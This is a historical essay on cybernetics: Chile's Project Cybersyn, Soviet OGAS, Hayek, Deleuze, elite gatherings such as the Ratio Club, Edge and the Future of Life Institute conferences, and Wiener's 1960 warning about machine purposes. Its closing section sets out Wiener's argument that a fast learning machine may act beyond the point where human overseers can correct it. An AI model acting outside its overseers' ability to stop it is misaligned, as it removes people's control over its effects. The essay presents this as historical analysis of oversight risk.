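Salvador Allende, a socialist, became Chile's president in November 1970 and set out to nationalise major industries within the existing constitution. By the end of 1971 the state had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other companies. Fewer than a quarter of the firms expropriated in the first year had been on the government's list, because workers sometimes seized factories without permission. The government divided the managers' posts among the parties in its coalition, whether or not each party had enough competent candidates. Some workers refused to listen to a manager from a rival party.

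In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer who held the third-highest post at CORFO, the state development corporation, wrote to Stafford Beer for advice. Beer had made his career in the British steel industry and had been trying to apply cybernetics to management since reading Wiener's book in 1950. He arrived in Santiago that November, for a fee of $500 a day, and Flores's team read the manuscript of his next book, *Brain of the Firm*. In its second edition, Beer called the word "firm" too restrictive because people were already applying his model to government in 1972.

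The viable system model has five levels, based on the human nervous system, that Beer believed every organisation needs to survive in a changing environment. Raúl Espejo, who directed the Chilean project, labelled the levels by their functions decades later in *The Cybersystemic Praxis Demands Governance Innovations* (2015). Medina describes how the levels would have worked in a state enterprise with several plants.

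| Level | Function | In a Chilean state enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Implementation | The plants, which largely run themselves |
| 2 | Coordination | The channel that carries production figures between plants and up to the director |
| 3 | Cohesion | The director of operations, who keeps the plants working together |
| 4 | Intelligence | An office for development and planning, which most enterprises lacked |
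| 5 | Policy | The government's appointed manager, who sets the overall direction and the required output |

If a loom breaks, the mill repairs it and nobody else needs to know. If the mill falls so far behind that a clothing plant runs short of cloth, the shortage shows up in the figures at level 2, and the director at level 3 can move cloth from elsewhere. If the shortage lasts, he brings in the planners at level 4, who consider whether to buy new looms or change the product, and the manager at level 5 decides. Beer wanted each level to absorb most of the trouble that reached it, so that the people at the top, who had a limited variety of responses, would deal only with what was left.

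Beer also claimed that the model is recursive, meaning that each level contains the same five-level structure. A plant is a viable system within an enterprise, which is within an industry, which is within a nation. He compared this to the genetic blueprint in every cell of a body. The comparison is not evidence that a ministry and a bodily organ need the same organisation. It also has political consequences, because a body may sacrifice some of its cells to survive. Beer accepted that one division might have to give way to the needs of the others, and that only the top level could settle such conflicts.

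On 12 November 1971 Beer explained all this to Allende, who had trained as a pathologist and followed the biology easily. When Beer reached level 5, where he had put the president, Allende leaned back and said, "At last, *el pueblo*" (the people). The story comes mainly from Beer. Allende may have meant it sincerely, but placing the people at the top of the diagram gave them no way to correct the president who spoke for them.

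### What Cybersyn was meant to do

The team called its system Cybersyn, from "cybernetics" and "synergy". The national computing agency could offer time on only one mainframe. But Medina recounts in *Project Cybersyn* that the state telecommunications company had 400 telex machines in storage, which the previous government had bought and never installed. Telex machines send typed messages to each other over a line. The team used them to connect state factories to CORFO, where staff could pass the factories' figures to the computer.

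Engineers visited each factory, drew a flow chart of its work and chose about five figures to follow, such as output or the use of raw materials. They also recorded the share of workers absent each day as a measure of "social unease". The factories were to send in their figures daily.

A program called Cyberstride then looked for unusual changes, using a forecasting method that Harrison and Stevens had published in 1971. If a mill that normally made 100 bales a day made 85, the program would estimate whether this was a one-day accident, a lasting drop or the start of a decline. It discarded ordinary variation so officials would not have to read every number from every plant.

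A serious change produced what Beer called an algedonic signal, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. The manager of the affected enterprise was to receive it first and have a fixed time to solve the problem in his own way. The staff would alert the committee for his industry only if he failed, and the senior management of CORFO after that. Beer called the choice of these recovery times "designing freedom". In Deutsch's terms, the recovery times deliberately add lag. A longer one gives the factory more independence but lets an unsolved problem spread for longer before anyone else can help.

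The two other parts were CHECO, a simulation of the Chilean economy on which officials could try out policies, and the operations room, which had a circle of seven inward-facing chairs and screens on the walls. The room's designers replaced the keyboard with large buttons that a user could thump to emphasise a point. Beer said this would suit workers' committees, but he also wanted to eliminate "the girl between themselves and the machinery", by which he meant the typist. Medina points out that this excluded clerical workers, most of them women, from the project's idea of a worker.

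In 1972 Beer proposed extending the feedback loop to citizens. In Project Cyberfolk, a representative sample of households would each have a meter to register pleasure or displeasure while a politician spoke on television. The government or studio would see the combined reading immediately, and Beer hoped officials would respond to complaints instead of repressing them. His team built only a handful of prototypes.

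The meter would have given feedback quickly, but viewers could only respond to the speech they were watching. A viewer who disliked both the proposed rent law and the existing one could turn the dial down, and the minister would not know why. She also could not raise a subject he had left out. A government that relied on these readings to correct itself might learn to give more agreeable speeches without changing any policy.

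### What it did

Cosma Shalizi, in his notebook entry *Project Cybersyn* (2022), lists the four parts from most to least complete and useful, starting with the telex network. The staff ran Cyberstride, but he considers it a failure as an early warning system because the figures took too long to get through the mainframe and back to the people who needed them. Delays on the first machine exceeded 48 hours, and the team moved to a less busy one. He found no record that any decision-maker consulted CHECO. The screens in the operations room showed slides that graphic designers had drawn by hand.

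By May 1973 the system included, to some degree, 26.7 per cent of the nationalised industries, which brought in half of the sector's revenue. Officials used the telex reports to prepare a daily summary for the president, with data that was a few days old instead of six months old. In the flour example, cutting the delay that much would allow much stronger corrections, but only if the government had spare flour and trucks.

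The network's main test came in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike against the government, joined by shopkeepers and professional associations. Flores set up an emergency centre in CORFO with about 20 telex machines, which handled some 2,000 messages a day. Staff used them to find out which roads were open, where fuel was running low and where the remaining trucks were. Gustavo Silva, CORFO's executive secretary for energy, later credited the network with coordinating 200 loyal trucks to counter the effects of 40,000 striking drivers. Americas Quarterly puts the number of blockading trucks at 50,000 and describes the strike as CIA-supported.

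On Silva's numbers, the 200 loyal trucks would have replaced 1.5 per cent of the missing haulage if each striker had one truck and each loyal truck did three times the normal work. Yet industrial output fell by only about 9 per cent, according to *Networked Information and Industrial Output* (Edwards, 2026). Factories must have relied heavily on stocks or other transport, although popular accounts often treat Silva's numbers as proof that the network beat the strike.

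Edwards compared monthly output in twenty industrial sectors with the predictions of a model of the strike's effects. The four sectors the government had prioritized exceeded their predicted output by an average of 17 index points. To test whether chance could explain their advantage over the other sectors, he reassigned the priority label at random. About one in ten random assignments gave an advantage at least as large (p = 0.100), which is weak evidence that the priority sectors were protected.

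It is even weaker evidence for the network, because the protection was concentrated in sectors with state ownership, simple supply chains and military help in distributing goods. A dispatcher who knew that a town needed bread still needed a truck to deliver it. Food and drink, which needed coordination most, gained no measurable protection from their priority status.

Allende ended the strike by a political compromise, bringing three senior officers into his cabinet. Shalizi argues that the telex network probably gave him time and a better bargaining position, but that the emergency centre used neither Cyberstride nor any cybernetic principle, and that telegrams would have worked as well. He is right about the software, but people in the centre did use reports of results to decide where to send trucks next, which is feedback even without a computer.

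In August 1973 the truck owners struck again, and the government again used the network. The network could locate trucks but could not stop opponents from attacking them, and 20 people had died by the middle of the month. On 8 September Allende asked to have the operations room moved to the presidential palace. Three days later the armed forces overthrew him, and he died in the palace. The new rulers tried to understand Cybersyn, gave up and dismantled the room.

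### Did it centralise control?

Critics had already called the project a tool of surveillance. Early in 1973 the Chilean magazine *Ercilla* compared it to Orwell's Big Brother, and the right-wing *Qué Pasa* announced that the government was controlling people by computer. Two British magazines, *New Scientist* and *Science for People*, published similar criticism.

Beer replied that he was making "the maximum effort towards the devolution of power". Alerts would go to the factory first. He wanted workers to use the operations room and to build the models of their own plants, because nobody knew a plant better than a man who had spent his life working in it. But he also admitted in April 1973 that his tools "could become instruments of oppression" if the government took them and ignored the new relations between workers and managers. The military government of Brazil and the apartheid government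 of South Africa had both invited him to build similar systems.

The evidence from the factories mostly supports the critics on who had control. Engineers were told to work with the workers' committees but often talked only to managers, and most workers never heard of the system. When Cyberstride detected a problem, the staff alerted the enterprise, the telex room and Espejo at the same time. Isaquino Benadof, who headed the Chilean programming team, recalled sending the results to CORFO without telling the factory managers. The recovery time was the main protection for a factory's independence, and it depended on officials choosing not to read a message they had already received.

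Some of Beer's colleagues did not share his aims. In May 1973 Espejo told him that ideological problems could wait and that the team could use its models to dismantle the bureaucracy. Another engineer, who had modelled the textile plants, wrote that he had not met a single manager who was really motivated by the central idea. He feared that the project would increase bureaucracy. Much later, Espejo gave a better defence of the idea than of the system he directed when he argued that transparency takes more than publishing information, and that citizens and policy-makers need to form their values together.

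But the critics exaggerated how much the government could see. Cybersyn gave it more information about factories, but not enough for the tyranny that *Qué Pasa* imagined. The government had about five figures per plant, mostly about production, from a quarter of the nationalised industries. Managers could also have sent false figures. At one appliance maker, employees used the figures to set bonuses, which gave people a reason to inflate them.

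Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) calls the project "a masterful branding effort" and argues that a small faction exploited the confusion after a textile strike in 1971 to strengthen its position in the coalition. Some evidence supports this. Beer commissioned a song about a computer for the factory floor and urged the government to feature Cybersyn in its propaganda. Flores hoped to build "a certain myth" around his scientific qualifications. But branding doesn't explain the 2,000 telexes a day, because officials in the middle of a crisis had no reason to send them for show.

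### The network that Soviet ministries refused

The Soviet Union, whose planned economy was far larger than Chile's, rejected cybernetics before adopting it. In the early 1950s Soviet philosophers and journalists attacked it as a reactionary pseudoscience, while engineers were building computers for the military. In 1955, two years after Stalin's death, the mathematicians Sergei Sobolev and Aleksei Lyapunov and the military engineer Anatoly Kitov defended the subject in the country's leading philosophy journal. In its new programme of 1961, the Communist Party called for the wide use of cybernetics in industry and planning.

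Kitov wanted planners to use military computers when the army did not need them. His superiors rejected the idea in 1959, and he lost his post and his party membership. Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, then proposed a civilian network called OGAS, the Russian initials of a nationwide automated system for collecting and processing information. He planned a main centre in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 local ones in factories and offices. He warned that without computers, the whole adult population would have to work on planning by 1980.

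OGAS was meant to support central command. The planners would still set the targets, and the network would let them see sooner who had missed one. Factories would have reported errors, but only Moscow could have changed the course. Beer's design at least gave factories, on paper, a period to act before anyone above them did.

The Ministry of Finance and the Central Statistical Administration, which already collected the country's figures, opposed the plan. At a Politburo meeting in October 1970, according to Glushkov, the finance minister Vasily Garbuzov recommended more modest uses for computers, such as controlling the lights in hen houses. The Politburo put off the national network and let ministries computerise their own factories. The ministries built separate systems that often could not exchange data, as Slava Gerovitch describes in *InterNyet* (2008).

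The ministries had good reasons to refuse. A factory manager who can make 120 tractors a month when his target is 100 may report 105, because reporting 120 would raise next year's target to 120. His ministry benefits too, since it can use the hidden capacity when something goes wrong. A network that revealed this capacity would have removed that protection and given power to whoever ran the network. The ministries were powerful in Deutsch's sense, because they did not have to learn and could stop Moscow from learning about them.

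Their opposition was probably not the only obstacle. Glushkov estimated the cost at 20 billion roubles or more, and Soviet telephone lines and computers were unreliable. A finished network could have shortened the lag in reporting, but managers would still have had reasons to falsify the figures it carried.

### Washington's fear of Soviet cybernetics

American officials took the Soviet plans more seriously than Garbuzov did. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, warned in a memorandum that the Soviet Union's commitment to cybernetics would give it a tremendous advantage. He thought that by 1970 self-teaching computers might be managing whole groups of Soviet industries by feedback.

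John J. Ford followed Soviet cybernetics for the CIA. In 1964 he led the founding of the American Society for Cybernetics in Washington to counter Soviet progress in the field. The other founders included people from IBM and the Atomic Energy Commission. Warren McCulloch, who had chaired the Macy conferences, became the society's first elected president. The CIA therefore had a documented part in the society's origin, but this does not show that the agency directed the members' research.

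The Americans seem to have mistaken Soviet plans for achievements. They read what Soviet leaders and scientists said they would build, and gave too little weight to the ministries that could block it.

### Beer and Hayek

Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian-born economist, shared Beer's starting point. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that no planner can collect what people know about their own time and place. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and buyers around the world use less of it, though most never hear about the mine. Hayek compared the price system to a system of telecommunications. He later used the language of feedback and self-organisation, and in the early 1960s he and Beer both attended Heinz von Foerster's symposium on self-organising systems in Illinois.

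*The science of the unknowable*, Andrew Pickering's history of Beer's work, finds in all of Beer's projects the same acceptance of an unknowable world that Pickering saw in Ashby's homeostat. Hayek could have shared that acceptance, but he and Beer disagreed about which institutions should follow from it. Hayek wanted general rules of property and contract, with no common goal for the economy, whereas Beer designed an organisation in which the parts act freely until a problem threatens the whole, and somebody at the top decides the purpose of the whole.

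Cybersyn had no equivalent of market prices for allocating scarce goods. If two mills ran short of cotton, Cyberstride could flag both, but it could not determine which should get the next bale. Managers and officials had to settle that through phone calls and argument. Shalizi therefore calls the system a "non-starter" as a replacement for market coordination. Using it to notice problems inside state enterprises was a more modest aim.

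Prices also leave out the needs of people who cannot pay. A family that needs milk but has no money does not raise the price of milk, so the market gives the dairy no reason to supply them. An official who counts hungry children may notice that need. Chile's government had raised wages to give poor people more influence in the market, and then faced shortages and inflation when consumption grew faster than production.

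Hayek's order also needs someone to set its rules. After the coup, General Augusto Pinochet's government used dictatorial powers to introduce free markets. Hayek visited Chile twice under Pinochet, and in 1981 he told a Chilean newspaper that he preferred a liberal dictator to a democratic government without liberalism. A government can therefore leave decisions about prices to buyers and sellers while keeping highly centralised power over the rules.

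### Governing through the sense of choice

The French philosopher Gilles Deleuze thought this combination was becoming the normal form of power. In *Postscript on the Societies of Control* (1990), he contrasted schools, barracks and factories, which confine people and shape them to a standard, with a newer kind of control that follows people everywhere and keeps adjusting. He argued that a factory paid a set wage, while a modern company constantly varies pay by performance. He borrowed from his colleague Félix Guattari the picture of a city where everyone has an electronic card that opens barriers but may not work on a certain day or between certain hours. Deleuze thought the computer that tracks where each person is mattered more than the barrier.

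Deleuze's essay is a few pages long and gives examples rather than evidence of how far the change had gone. Prisons and set wages did not disappear. But he identified a practical difficulty for anyone who wants to object. A worker whose pay follows a formula that changes a little every week may not be able to name a decision to protest against, as they could if their wage fell by a tenth.

Anna-Verena Nosthoff, a philosopher at the University of Oldenburg, connects this kind of power to cybernetics in her book *Kybernetik und Kritik* ("Cybernetics and Critique"). According to taz's *Buch über „Kybernetik und Kritik“*, she counts Allende's Chile among the states she calls "feedback-logical". In Deutschlandfunk Kultur's *Wie unser Verhalten gesteuert wird*, she argues that in cybernetics, freedom and control are always parts of one loop. Users of a digital platform feel that they are choosing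 freely, and the company uses that feeling to steer them. The system learns from what they click on and shows them the choices most likely to keep them there. Mead had worried about planners who manipulate people towards a fixed end, but on a platform the planner can keep adjusting the means to each person.

Chile is an awkward example for her because most workers did not know that Cybersyn existed, so it could hardly have steered them through their sense of choosing freely. Her account better fits the factory managers, who could solve a problem as they liked as long as their figures returned to the range CORFO's engineers had set within the time allowed. It also fits Cyberfolk, where viewers would have felt that the government was listening while the politicians kept control of the subject.

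Nosthoff also warns that a state that predicts what people will do could defuse criticism before anyone expresses it. Suppose a city predicts a protest over bus fares in one district and quietly lowers the fares there. The residents save money, as they should under a responsive government. But they never hold the meeting where they would have learned that people in the next district have the same complaint, so citizens are less able to act together.

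Defenders of feedback can answer that every government influences people, and that a feedback loop is accountable if the people inside it can see and change it. A smartwatch wearer can check how she slept, change the target or take the watch off. Voters use a slower loop when they dismiss a government whose results they dislike. On this view, a government without feedback is harder to hold to account because it acts without finding out what happens.

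The defence is sound, but people gain much less from seeing a loop than from being able to change it. Nosthoff points out that many users know social media can be addictive but still find it hard to leave, because so much of their communication and public debate takes place there. The bus passengers would need to know that fares depend on a prediction and have a council that could forbid the practice. Deleuze's worker would need the formula for his pay and a union able to renegotiate it.

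Cybersyn could have come closer to this standard without better computers. Workers could have helped choose the five figures, read every alert about their own plant and bargained over the recovery time. Beer wanted some of this, and his team drew up training programmes for it before the coup. Involving workers would have slowed the government somewhat, and workers who choose their own measures may choose easy ones, so officials and workers would still have had to negotiate over what counted as a problem.

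## Private gatherings that carried cybernetics to AI debates

Cybersyn's engineers mostly talked to factory managers, so workers had little say in which figures counted. The host of a private gathering similarly decides who has a say when he chooses whom to invite. He may also pick the subject, decide what outsiders can read afterwards, and arrange the funding. Several such gatherings connect the cyberneticians of the 1940s to people who argue about AI today. In some cases a document shows one person changing another's mind, but in others the records show only that two people belonged to the same group or that two groups worked in a similar way.

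### The Ratio Club

In July 1949 John Bates, a neurologist at the National Hospital for Nervous Diseases in London, wrote to the brain scientist Grey Walter proposing a dining club with a simple meal, easy chairs, a blackboard and a speaker who had not prepared much. In *The Ratio Club*, Husbands and Holland use members' papers and interviews to reconstruct what followed. Bates invited people he knew who he said "had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared". He barred professors so that junior scientists could argue freely. Ross Ashby, who was 46, wrote in his journal that he did not know how he had got in, though his youthful looks might have helped.

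Bates told the first meeting that the club had no sociologists, and his choice of guests seems to have shaped the agenda. Ashby circulated 28 discussion topics in 1950, four of which concerned the economy or government, including how to reorganise the Civil Service on cybernetic lines. None of the titles recorded for the club's 38 known meetings is about either subject. The neurologists and engineers who attended talked about nerves, noise, probability and machines that learn.

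Alan Turing joined after the first meeting, when the zoologist John Pringle asked for a mathematician to keep the biologists in order. On 7 December 1950 Turing spoke about educating a digital computer. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked under him as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park, attended the talk as Bates's guest. Two days later Good wrote to apologise for talking too much and ask to join. He became the twenty-first member, and Bates then closed the membership.

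Good, Turing and Ashby were all members of the club. Good later argued that an intelligent machine could design a still more intelligent one, but the club's history contains no evidence that he got the idea there. He already knew Turing. Turing and Ashby had been in touch since 1946, when Turing suggested that Ashby simulate his models of the brain on a computer instead of building a special machine.

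The evidence of influence is better for other members. When Bates invited the physiologist Horace Barlow, he enclosed Claude Shannon's papers on information theory, which Barlow had not seen. Barlow built much of his work on vision around them, and half a century later he still traced it to those evenings. Ashby's journal for April 1950 is stronger evidence than Barlow's memory because it was written at the time. It records an argument Ashby lost after trying to work out how much information an animal's genes must contain. Thomas Gold, who later became a famous astrophysicist, replied that once the machinery for producing something exists, a single bit can set it to work on the most complicated organisation.

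The club had no patron. Members paid about five shillings an evening, plus their own train fares. By late 1951 at least half of them were missing meetings, and most of these lived outside London. Philip Woodward, a mathematician at a radar laboratory, had to use his annual leave to attend. The members then agreed to start earlier, to fit two papers into each meeting, and to hold two meetings a year outside London. This seems to have helped for a while.

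Ashby wanted to turn the club into an open scientific society and proposed Professor J. Z. Young as a member. D. A. Sholl, who worked in the department Young headed, protested that members could speak freely only because academic rank played no part. This was a good argument for excluding Young, but a closed list also excluded people merely because Bates had never met them.

The Ratio Club published no record of its discussions. Holland and Husbands (2011), in *The origins of British cybernetics*, contrast it with the later Macy conferences, whose transcripts reached people who had never attended. The club could influence others only through what its members did later.

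### Cage, Brockman and Brand

In New York in the 1960s, the composer John Cage served mushroom dinners to a small circle of young artists and talked to them about consciousness, often drawing on Wiener. One evening he gave a copy of *Cybernetics* to John Brockman, a young financial consultant who organised theatre and film events in his spare time. Two years later Brockman and his friend Stewart Brand spent two days in Menlo Park, California, reading it together and underlining nearly every page.

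Whole Earth Redux's *Reality as They Made It*, an essay by the historian Sebastian Fernandez-Mulligan, takes both scenes from Brockman's own account. Brockman made a career of knowing remarkable people, so his account should be treated with some caution. But Brand certainly knew of cybernetics by 1968, when he published the first *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to books and tools for people who wanted to live more independently. It included notices of Wiener and Ashby, as Gaian Systems' *CCI 1.1. Introduction to the Cybernetic Countercultures Intensive* points out. The notices don't show that Brockman's copy introduced Brand to their ideas.

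Bateson's influence on Brand is much easier to document, because Brand described it himself. He wrote in 1974 that *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* had convinced him that people could understand far more of whole systems than he had thought, and that much lay "wholesomely beyond understanding". He made Bateson the leading figure in his next magazine, *CoEvolution Quarterly*. Brand's Point Foundation, which distributed the *Catalog*'s profits, also gave $10,000 towards a book on second-order cybernetics that Heinz von Foerster produced with his students.

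### Bateson on conscious purpose

In lectures from 1967 and 1968, reprinted in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, Bateson argued that conscious purpose is dangerous in a world made of feedback loops. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A body, a family or a forest stays in balance through circuits, in which the effects of each part eventually come back to it.
2. Consciousness receives only a small sample of what is going on, and a person's purposes select the sample.
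3. Someone who wants a result therefore notices the steps that lead to it, which are only one arc of the circuit, and misses how the result acts back on its causes.
4. With weak tools, he does little harm by acting on this partial view. With modern technology he can destroy the balance on which he depends.

Insecticides are a good test of the argument, and Bateson discussed DDT in similar terms. Biologists have a standard model of pests, x, and the predators that eat them, y:

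dx/dt = x(a − by)

dy/dt = y(dx − c)

In this model, a is the rate at which pests multiply, c is the rate at which predators die without food, and b and d measure the effects of predators eating pests. In the long run, the pests average c/d and the predators a/b. If a farmer sprays a poison that kills both at a rate s, smaller than a, the averages become (c + s)/d and (a − s)/b, so there are more pests and fewer predators.

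With a = 1, b = 0.1, c = 0.5 and d = 0.005, an unsprayed plot averages 100 pests and 10 ladybirds. Spraying at a rate of 0.1 changes the averages to 120 pests and 9 ladybirds. The farmer correctly credits the poison for the dead pests he sees after each spraying, but he doesn't see that other pests survive because there are fewer ladybirds to eat them.

But the people who wrote down these equations did so consciously and on purpose. A farmer who knows them can stop spraying and plant hedges where ladybirds survive the winter. If this lowers c from 0.5 to 0.4, the average number of pests falls to 80. So the example counts against acting on a partial picture of the loop, and purposeful action works better once the picture includes the rest of it.

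Bateson answered this by comparing consciousness to a television screen. A television that displayed everything going on inside itself would need extra parts to do so, and then more parts to display what those were doing. He was right that nobody can be conscious of a whole system, but the farmer only needs to know about the parts of the circuit that affect his crop. Bateson's warning is strongest when nobody yet knows which parts those are, and in that case small, reversible steps make more sense than giving up purpose. He hoped that art, religion and contact with nature would correct the narrowness of conscious aims, but he offered no way to tell when they had done so.

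Bateson complained that engineers' talk of inputs and outputs "draws a line across the systemic structure", and his complaint also applies to people who organise meetings. A host may see his guests as the input and their ideas as the output, and overlook how the guests and donors influence him.

### The catalogue and the club

The first page of the *Whole Earth Catalog* began "We are as gods" and welcomed a new kind of personal power as an alternative to the power of governments and large companies. Anyone could buy the *Catalog* and order what it listed. Brockman, who became its literary agent in 1979, founded the invitation-only Reality Club in New York in 1981 with the physicist Heinz Pagels. Members could not bring friends or spouses, and nobody could ask for an invitation, so Good could not have joined the way he joined the Ratio Club. When the journalist Steven Levy asked whether the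 club was elitist, Brockman replied that only "a tiny minority of people" did the thinking that mattered for everyone else.

Brand was among the first people Brockman invited, and von Foerster was an early guest, so the club shared members with the Macy conferences and the *Catalog*.

Brand's openness had limits, because he decided what went into his magazines. In 1975 he asked several people to comment on the astronomer Carl Sagan's conjecture about when energy flowing through a system builds order and when it destroys it. Bateson asked whether the conjecture could explain what happens to a family whose members trust one another until somebody claims one of them is a spy. The Chilean biologist Francisco Varela sent two closely typed pages, which Brand apparently declined to print.

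Brockman later used the same format, putting one provocative question to many chosen people. He and Brand had been friends for decades, so he may have borrowed it, but without evidence such as a letter, we can only say the formats are similar.

In 1996 Brockman moved the club to a website, Edge.org, with the existing members as its first contributors. Its motto, printed on pages such as Edge's *Rebooting Civilization II*, is that anyone seeking the edge of knowledge should put sophisticated minds in a room together. The public could now read the conversation, but only people Brockman invited could join it.

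*Possible Minds*, which Brockman edited in 2019, used the same method for AI. Its 25 contributors took Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* as their common starting point. They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and the historian Peter Galison, who had written about Wiener's enemy pilot. The book shows that Brockman brought Wiener's work into a discussion of AI, but not that the contributors, who disagreed with one another, got their opinions from Wiener.

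In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his chapter of the book, Pinker praises Wiener's account of purpose and rejects most warnings about AI. He also follows Wiener in judging a society's health by whether information from its members can affect how it is governed. If the same test is applied to a forum, Edge does badly, because its readers had no regular way to change the subject or the guest list.

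### A patron at the table

Attendance at the Ratio Club fell partly because members could not afford the fares. Edge found a rich donor who could solve that problem, the financier Jeffrey Epstein. In 2019, after Epstein was arrested on sex trafficking charges and died in custody, BuzzFeed News examined the Edge Foundation's tax filings from 2001 to 2017.

| Edge Foundation, 2001–2017 | Amount |
|---|---|
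| Gifts from foundations linked to Epstein | $638,000 |
| Gifts from all other donors | about $219,000 |
| Income from book contracts | about $1,480,000 |
| Website, fees and other running costs | about $1,270,000 |
| Travel, conferences and meetings | $706,000 |

Epstein's foundations gave 74 per cent of the donations to Edge, but only about 27 per cent of its donations and book income combined. Edge could have run its website without his money. The gatherings depended more on it, because book income and other donors would have left about $429,000 after running costs, enough for three-fifths of what Edge spent on travel and meetings.

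The filings show no gifts from Epstein between 2006 and 2008, when he was under investigation and then in prison for sex crimes. He resumed in 2009 and gave at least $50,000 a year for three years. In 2011 he attended Edge's "billionaires' dinner", where the guests also included Jeff Bezos, Sergey Brin and Elon Musk. His last recorded gift was $30,000 in 2015, and Brockman held the last dinner that March. The timing suggests that the dinners depended on his money, though Brockman may have had other reasons for ending them.

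Epstein gained the company of famous scientists when he needed to repair his reputation. Brockman helped make this possible because he ran Edge and was also the literary agent for many of its contributors. Pinker told Scientific American that he had flown to a conference on Epstein's plane at the request of Brockman, his agent. Edge awarded the physicist David Deutsch a $100,000 prize that Epstein had funded. Deutsch thought Edge had told him the sponsor's name, but he had not recognized it.

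The filings do not show that Epstein chose any topics or changed what anyone at Edge thought about AI, and his recorded gifts stopped four years before *Possible Minds*. A patron who wants respectability can get it by attending, without setting the agenda. Brockman decided whom to invite, but his need for money gave a donor some control over him.

### Puerto Rico and Asilomar

Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, started the Future of Life Institute with three colleagues in 2014 to reduce the dangers of powerful technologies. Both later wrote for *Possible Minds*. Russell contributed to an exchange on the risks of AI that Edge published in November 2014, and less than two months later he attended the institute's first conference, in Puerto Rico. Edge and the institute drew on some of the same people, but this does not show that Edge inspired the conference. *Possible Minds* cannot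 have inspired it, because the book came out four years later.

The institute brought AI researchers together with people who worried about machines far more intelligent than humans. It kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. The guests included Musk, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, then at Google. Like Bates, the organisers thought people would speak more freely without an audience.

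The conference produced an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial, which more than 8,000 people eventually signed. Ten days after it ended, Musk announced a $10 million gift to the institute. Later in 2015 the institute awarded about $7 million, mostly from this gift, to 37 research projects chosen from nearly 300 applications. Musk had already been warning about AI in public for months, so the conference didn't persuade him of the danger, but it may well have affected where his money went.

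In January 2017 the institute held a second conference at Asilomar, California. The organisers drafted a list of principles from earlier reports, asked the guests for comments, and had small groups revise the wording on site. They kept only the principles that at least 90 per cent of attendees supported, which left 23. The repeated revision is similar to Delphi, but the institute did not present it as a Delphi study.

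Because each principle needed 90 per cent support, 11 objectors in a room of 100 could remove one. This requirement favoured wording that nobody had much reason to oppose. One principle was that teams building AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". It did not specify which standards, or what a company should do if a competitor ignored them.

Thousands of people signed the principles, including Hassabis and Sutskever. In 2018 the California legislature endorsed them in a nonbinding resolution. In March 2023 the institute published another open letter, asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. In it, the institute quoted the Asilomar principle that advanced AI needs "commensurate care and resources" and said that this level of planning was not happening, even though some of the laboratories' leading figures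 had signed the principle.

### Did any of the gatherings change a decision?

It is hard to tell how much the gatherings themselves mattered, because hosts choose guests who already stand out or already care about the subject. Ratio Club members wrote 14 of the 22 full papers in the first issue of the leading journal of information theory, but Bates had picked them because they were already working on such questions. Similarly, researchers who travelled to Puerto Rico to discuss AI safety were probably more interested in it than those who stayed at home.

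Better evidence would include a record of what someone intended before the meeting. Ashby's journal provides this on one narrow point. For an AI company, the evidence would be a budget or release plan from the week before, a changed version from the month after, and a memorandum that gives the meeting as the reason. Signatures are weaker evidence, because people can sign a principle without changing what they do. An organiser with more suitable candidates than seats could also invite some of them at random, then compare what the invited and uninvited candidates did over the next few years.

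The institute's grants allow a similar comparison. Applicants who narrowly won money in 2015 were probably similar to those who narrowly missed it. If many more of the winners were still working on AI safety five years later, the money made a difference. This would measure the effect of Musk's gift, though, not of the conversations in Puerto Rico.

There is better evidence that an earlier meeting at Asilomar had an effect. In 1974, a group of biologists asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar and agreed on safety precautions matched to the risk of each experiment. The next year, the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants. It had set up a committee on the subject before the meeting, so it might have issued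 rules anyway. But laboratories that broke these rules could lose their funding, whereas they faced no penalty for ignoring the 2017 principles.

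## Wiener's warning about machine purposes, and the replies

Wiener gave his best-known warning about machines in a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959. The journal *Science* printed a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He argued that a machine could do great harm by pursuing exactly the purpose that people had given it.

Others had already worried about machines taking control. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of such ideas, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists Alan Turing in 1951 and I. J. Good in 1959. Wiener used his work on feedback to explain how people might fail to stop a machine even when they had the means to.

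### Why correction may come too late

Many people assumed that nothing comes out of a machine that nobody put in, and concluded that they could always step in and change what it was doing. Wiener rejected both the assumption and the conclusion. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine that learns can find strategies its makers did not foresee.
2. It can act faster than people can work out what it is doing.
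3. People act by feedback, so they need information showing that something is wrong before they can correct it.
4. With a fast machine, that information may arrive after the harm is done.
5. When people cannot interfere in time, the outcome depends on the purpose they put in at the start, so it must be the purpose they really want.

Wiener's evidence that machines can surprise their makers came from checkers (draughts). A program at IBM chose its moves by adding up weighted scores for things like pieces won and freedom to move. It could also review past games and change the weights to those that best matched winning play. After 10 to 20 hours of training, it could beat its programmer. But it could not add new factors to its list, and it played endgames clumsily because it used the same weights from start to finish.

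The helmsman's formula shows why speed matters. Suppose a machine drifts off course by one unit every second, and its supervisor corrects it using information that is a minute old. With that much lag, the gain must stay below about 0.026, so the error cannot settle below about 38 units. If the machine did everything ten times as fast and the supervisor's delay stayed the same, the error would be about ten times as large.

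Wiener compared such a supervisor to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot sense their position, so he falls over. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master returns. Wiener added that if the boy had needed to search his master's library for the spell to stop the broom, he might have drowned before he found it.

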